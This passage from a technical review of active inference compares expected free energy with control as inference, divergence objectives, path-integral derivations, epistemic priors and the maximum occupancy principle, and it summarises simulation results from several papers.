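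In control as inference, the agent's model of the world stays unbiased. The theory adds a variable that records whether a time step was optimal, and makes the probability of optimality proportional to the exponential of the reward. The agent then infers its actions by assuming that it acted optimally. The objective contains the expected reward and, when the agent chooses an action for each state, a term that keeps its choices as random as possible. It can also contain a term that steers the agent away from ambiguous observations. The objective has no information gain term, so any exploration comes from the randomness of the agent's choices.

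Active inference encodes goals by biasing the agent's prior over observations, without adding a variable. In the EFE, the posterior over hidden states can then combine with the prior over states to form the information gain. To check that the information gain depends on where the goals are placed, Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference with the goals in the likelihood, p~(o|x), and the ordinary prior over states. The information gain disappears in this variant, and with a suitable choice of likelihood, the objective becomes the one that control as inference uses when states are fully visible.

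The location of the goals only partly explains why the EFE has an information gain and control as inference doesn't. The agent also needs a suitable objective, because the FEF can use the same biased prior over observations and still, with exact inference, give no net reward for information.

The two approaches also suggest different views of the mind. Control as inference separates perception, which aims at accuracy, from control. Active inference mixes them, and Millidge and colleagues connect this with theories that treat perception and action as one continuous flow. The FEEF gives the agent a separate unbiased model, which moves active inference some way back towards separating perception from control.

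### Evidence and divergence

In 2021 the group placed all these objectives in a more general scheme. Tschantz is an author of the first version of the paper, from March, and Millidge lists him as one in his thesis, but the last version, from November, names only Millidge, Seth and Buckley. Millidge and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent could pursue a wanted distribution:

```
Evidence objective:     maximize  E_p(o|actions)[ ln p~(o) ]

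Divergence objective:   minimize  KL[ p(o|actions) || p~(o) ]
```

The evidence objective, which is the expected log evidence, corresponds to ordinary reward maximization. An agent with this objective looks for the most wanted observation and tries to make it certain. An agent with a divergence objective tries to reproduce the whole wanted distribution, including the less wanted parts. Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley illustrate this with a simulation built from two Gaussians, or bell curves. The agent's predictions concentrate around the largest peak under the evidence objective and match the overall shape under the divergence objective. The two objectives coincide when the wanted distribution has one very sharp peak.

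They differ by a single term, the entropy of the predicted observations:

```
divergence = expected surprise − entropy of predicted observations
```

An agent that minimizes the divergence therefore tries to keep its future varied while getting what it wants. The authors argue that this is where information-seeking comes from, because in a model with hidden states the entropy splits in two:

```
entropy of predicted observations = information gain + ambiguity
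```

Information gain does appear as part of a divergence, without anyone adding it by hand, but so does ambiguity. An agent that values their sum has no reason to prefer one to the other. The entropy of 0.693 is all information gain for the cue and all ambiguity for the coin toss. Millidge and colleagues mention that the agent also maximizes ambiguity, but they still describe the result as directed, information-seeking exploration, although the agent seeks varied observations whether or not they are informative.

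The FEEF belongs with the divergence objectives, since a divergence over observations and states together is never less than the divergence over observations alone. The EFE falls between the two types, because it rewards the informative part of the entropy but not the noise. According to the paper, the EFE is an upper bound on the divergence over observations only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. But the paper's equation implies that the information gain must not exceed the entropy. With discrete observations and exact inference, it never does, because an observation can't carry more information than its entropy. The EFE then exceeds the divergence by exactly the ambiguity. The EFE is therefore better justified than the paper suggests, since an agent that minimizes it limits the gap between the observations it predicts and the ones it wants, and also avoids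 noise.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that the distinction could explain a well-known oddity in human choices. Suppose one of two options is correct 70 per cent of the time and the other is correct the rest of the time. Someone who always picks the first will be right 70 per cent of the time, but people often pick each option about as frequently as it is correct, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching and have often treated it as a mistake. For an agent with a divergence objective, however, matching a distribution is the goal. Millidge and colleagues add that probability matching slightly reduces performance in a stable task but should help in a changing one, where continued exploration matters.

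The explanation works only if people's wanted distribution has the same 70–30 shape as the payoffs, and the theory gives no reason why it should. Someone who only wants to be paid would have a wanted distribution concentrated on payment and would behave much the same under either objective. The authors fit no behavioural data, but they call for experiments to test whether people follow evidence objectives, divergence objectives or neither.

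## Later derivations, criticisms and rival objectives

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues agree with Millidge and colleagues that the EFE is not a bound on surprise. They call the VFE and the EFE "fundamentally different kinds of functionals" and derive the EFE from physics instead.

### A derivation from the physics of paths

The derivation starts in continuous time, where Tschantz, Millidge and Buckley had thought a principled origin for the expected free energy might still be found.

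1. The states of any system change through a predictable flow plus random fluctuations. A system that lasts keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, so its states have a steady probability distribution.
2. To tell a creature apart from its surroundings, Friston and colleagues divide the states into external, sensory, active and internal ones. External and internal states affect each other only through the sensory and active ones. At steady state, the internal and active states tend to move as if they were reducing the VFE.
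3. That covers responses to the present but not planning. For planning, Friston and colleagues turn to whole paths through time. The action of a path, in the physicist's sense, is its negative log probability, so the path of least action is the most probable one.
4. They assume that the creature's own states, including its sensory states, have no random fluctuations, although the outside world can stay random. They defend this by size: single neurons are noisy, but averages over thousands of them are almost noiseless.
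5. For any particular external path, what the creature senses then fixes what it does, and what it does fixes what it senses. The two have the same probability, so one can replace the other in the formula for the EFE.

Write x for the external path, o for the sensory path and a for the creature's own path of active and internal states. Then

```
G(a) = E_p(o,x|a)[ ln p(x|a) − ln p(x) − ln p(o|x) ]

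     = E_p(x|a)[ ln p(x|a) − ln p(x) − ln p(a|x) ]

     = − ln p(a)
```

The first line is risk plus ambiguity, with external paths as the hidden states. The replacement gives the second line, and the third follows from the rules of probability. (Friston and colleagues make the replacement on average, but with discrete paths, as here, it holds for each path separately.) The EFE of a path is therefore its action, and the creature's most probable path is the one with the lowest EFE.

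This gives the EFE a meaning that doesn't depend on the two conditions of the 2021 critique. But p(x), which modellers normally use to specify what the agent wants, is now the probability of the external paths that such a creature meets. The identity holds for every creature that satisfies the assumptions, curious or not. If a creature rarely explores, its exploratory paths are improbable and so have a high EFE. Friston and colleagues can rearrange the formula to show an information gain term, but it doesn't follow that creatures seek information. They might not mind this objection much, since they compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, which describes motion in general and isn't a method for producing a particular movement.

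The assumption about fluctuations is a bigger problem because it rules out noisy senses, such as the blocked nose in the milk example. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, quote Friston's group as admitting that the ambiguity term is "redundant as a description of conservative particles", meaning things without fluctuations. The group keeps the term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. But without ambiguity, the EFE and the FEEF are equal, so the derivation gives no reason to prefer the EFE in the noisy, discrete-time models where the two differ.

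### Priors that turn the VFE into the EFE

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology keeps the formula for the VFE and changes the agent's model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the model by a wanted distribution over states, p~(x), and by what they call epistemic priors. If the agent already knows the parameters of its model, two of these priors are enough:

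```
e1(policy) ∝ exp( entropy of q(x|policy) )

e2(x)      ∝ exp( − entropy of q(o|x) )
```

The first favours policies that leave many states open, and the second favours states that produce predictable observations. The VFE contains minus the logarithm of every factor in the model. Leaving out normalizing constants, the added factors contribute

```
− E ln p~(x) − entropy of q(x|policy)   =  risk

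+ average entropy of q(o|x)             =  ambiguity
```

and the whole becomes

```
F = E_q(policy)[ EFE ]  +  E_q[ ln q(o,x,policy) − ln p(o,x,policy) ]

complexity
```

Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the unaltered model. It also affects the choice of policy, so a policy becomes less probable if it has a high EFE or requires the agent's beliefs to depart from that model. A third prior covers unknown parameters and favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about them, which Nuijten and colleagues call novelty.

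So the EFE can be part of a genuine VFE. But each epistemic prior is the exponential of the term it contributes, and Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to get this result. The priors also depend on q, the beliefs the agent is still working out, so the agent has to solve for both together.

The history of the method also suggests that the priors are a choice. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) rewrote an earlier set of priors from the same group as corrections to the entropy terms of the VFE. Those corrections included no separate reward for learning parameters, whereas the ones in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* include one, and the VFE is compatible with both. Modellers also choose the wanted distribution by hand, apparently without objection, but people valued the usual argument because it seemed to make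 a separate choice about exploration unnecessary.

The experiments test whether agents behave differently with these terms. In the T-maze, a cue reveals which of two arms holds a reward. In the Reactivity Maze, moves can fail, and the agent can take a small, safe reward or look at a cue and try for a larger one. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. One comparison agent has a "planning correction", which stops it from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favor.

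| Agent | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFE with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| VFE with planning correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| VFE with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Standard EFE, fixed action sequences | 100% | 61% | Too large to run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Too large to run |

Sophisticated inference is a version of active inference in which the agent also predicts how its beliefs will change. The results come from 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in DoorKey. No agent without an information term visited the cue in either maze. The standard EFE agent visited it in only 66 per cent of Reactivity Maze episodes, because it scored fixed sequences of actions and so couldn't plan to react to what it saw. In DoorKey, the agent comes across the key and door as it moves around, and the epistemic priors gave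 no advantage over the planning correction.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* argues that EFE planning needs the planning correction as well as the epistemic ones, and tests them separately over 1,000 episodes of three other games. In Frozen Lake, one action makes all later observations of the holes in the ice more reliable. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is valuable before sampling it, but each check gives a single noisy reading. In Wumpus World, a scan makes faint signs of nearby dangers clearer for one step.

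| Corrections | Frozen Lake success | RockSample reward | Wumpus World success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Only the agent with all the corrections ever checked a rock, and it collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones. The others walked straight to the exit. The earlier method matched the fully corrected agent in Frozen Lake, where reducing ambiguity is enough to make the scan worthwhile, but not in the other games, where looking is useful because the agent learns about the layout.

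These ablations show that the information terms matter for planners of this kind. The comparison agents can plan different actions for different states, but not for different observations, so a cue can't improve any later decision in their plans and has no value to them. A planner that tracked its own future beliefs would visit the cue in the T-maze for reward alone, since knowing the correct arm raises its chance of success from a half to certainty. Millidge and colleagues suspected that proper planning would produce exploration without a bonus, and these experiments don't rule this out.

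### Four formulas and a limit on preferences

Papers on active inference define the EFE in several ways and often treat the definitions as interchangeable. Champion and colleagues ask whether four common formulas follow from a single definition. They separate the agent's forecast from its target, the distribution it wants, and assume that states produce observations in the same way in both. They then get

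```
   risk over observations + ambiguity

=  − information gain − extrinsic value

≤  risk over states + ambiguity

=  − entropy of predicted states − E[ ln p~(o,x) ]
```

If we define the EFE by the first line, the second line equals it and the other two are upper bounds on it, so Champion and colleagues count all four as recovered. But they find no derivation of the first line from anything more basic, and its only support is that it seems sensible.

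The EFE can also be defined as risk over states plus ambiguity. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston justifies this definition by assuming that the agent reaches the states it wants. The last line is equal to this definition, but the formula with information gain is only a lower bound, so Champion and colleagues don't count that formula as recovered. The formula that makes exploration visible therefore lacks a justification. Champion and colleagues credit Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley with an early statement of the difference between the VFE and the EFE, and their own result adds to the case that the information gain still needs an explanation.

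The shared assumption about observations also limits what an agent can want. Suppose there are two states, and each yields its own observation 80 per cent of the time. If the agent wants the first state with probability c, it must want the first observation with probability

```
0.8c + 0.2(1 − c)
```

This probability is at most 0.8, even if the agent wants the first state for certain. For the agent to want the observation with probability 0.9, c would have to be about 1.17, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

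The same limit applies to the milk example. The owner wants to smell something 60 per cent of the time, and even fresh milk sometimes smells off, so the wanted probability of an off smell can't go below 0.06. The original 0.1 is above that minimum, but the 0.02 used for the stronger dislike is below it, so no distribution over states would produce it.

Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can avoid the problem by using preferences over only states or only observations. The limit disappears, and all four formulas are equal, when each state has its own unmistakable observation. This case is the discrete counterpart of the one without fluctuations that Friston's group studied.

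An appendix deals more directly with the biased generative model, which can keep either the agent's posterior or its likelihood. Some earlier papers kept both, but Champion and colleagues prove that the agent's preferences over states must then equal its ordinary prior, so it wants only what it already expects. (The proof divides by the likelihood, so it assumes that every state can produce every observation.) The two constructions are therefore real alternatives, and the choice between them decided whether the FEEF had an information gain term.

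### An agent that only keeps its options open

If nothing forces an agent to use the EFE, it could instead use an objective that contains neither preferences nor a reward for information. One such objective is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) derives the measure of variety, a discounted entropy, from the requirements that rarer paths count for more, that the measure is smooth, and that the values of successive parts of a path add up. Such an agent avoids death without a separate reward for survival, because death would leave it with no actions to choose from.

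*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything and compared it with active inference on a five-by-five grid. Two opposite corners contain food sources that empty and refill at random. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 from a full source, can store up to 30 and dies at zero. The active inference agent minimizes the EFE and has equal preferences for all states except death. A precision parameter sets how strictly it follows the EFE.

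Raising the precision from 0.5 to 10 lengthened the active inference agent's average life from 539 steps to 4,883, but the agent settled at one food source and nearly stopped visiting the rest of the grid. The occupancy agent wandered when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when it had 15 units or less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared the two agents at a precision of 0.8, where they lived about equally long.

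| Measure | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

They also tested an empowerment agent, which stayed near one source. But it planned only five steps ahead, and the sources are eight steps apart.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent both explores and survives, while the active inference agent trades one for the other. The stated preferences imply a penalty for death of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 100 because the active inference agent was otherwise too cautious. The lower penalty helped that agent explore, so using the implied value would probably have widened the gap between the two agents.

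Their choice of formula may have had the opposite effect, giving the agent less reason to travel. They add risk over location and energy to ambiguity about the food. Away from a source, the food signal is random with even odds, so the agent avoids 0.69 nats of ambiguity at every step it stands on a source, however little it learns there. If an information gain term replaced the ambiguity term, another look at a source the agent had just seen full would be worth 0.50 nats, and a look at one it had not checked for a long time would be worth 0.69. The agent would then have more reason to travel. Champion and colleagues had asked whether the choice between risk over states and risk over observations affects behaviour, and this grid would be a good place to test that.

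An agent can also vary its actions without seeking information. In these simulations, the occupancy agent's objective counted only the entropy of its actions, so it had no reason to learn about the food except to stay alive. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore more widely if the uncertainty weren't confined to the food. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the two theories are closer than they look, because active inference also favours varied actions once its inference about policies is included. In his view, the main remaining difference is whether the constraints are explicit.

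### What the critics did next

Tschantz and Buckley have since used the EFE themselves in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with Friston and four others. Both list VERSES, a company in Los Angeles, as an affiliation alongside Sussex. The paper scores policies with the standard EFE and adds another kind of information gain, about which of several candidate models of the world is correct. In its simulations, an agent looks at coloured balls to work out the hidden rule that determines the correct answer.

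Millidge and Tschantz also worked with Friston and others on pymdp, a 2022 software library for active inference. Nuijten and colleagues used it to run their standard EFE agents.

None of this contradicts the 2021 critique, which allowed that the EFE might be a good objective in practice. But the 2025 paper also attributes the EFE's origin to the path-integral version of the free energy principle, the derivation from physics that Friston's group published after the critique.
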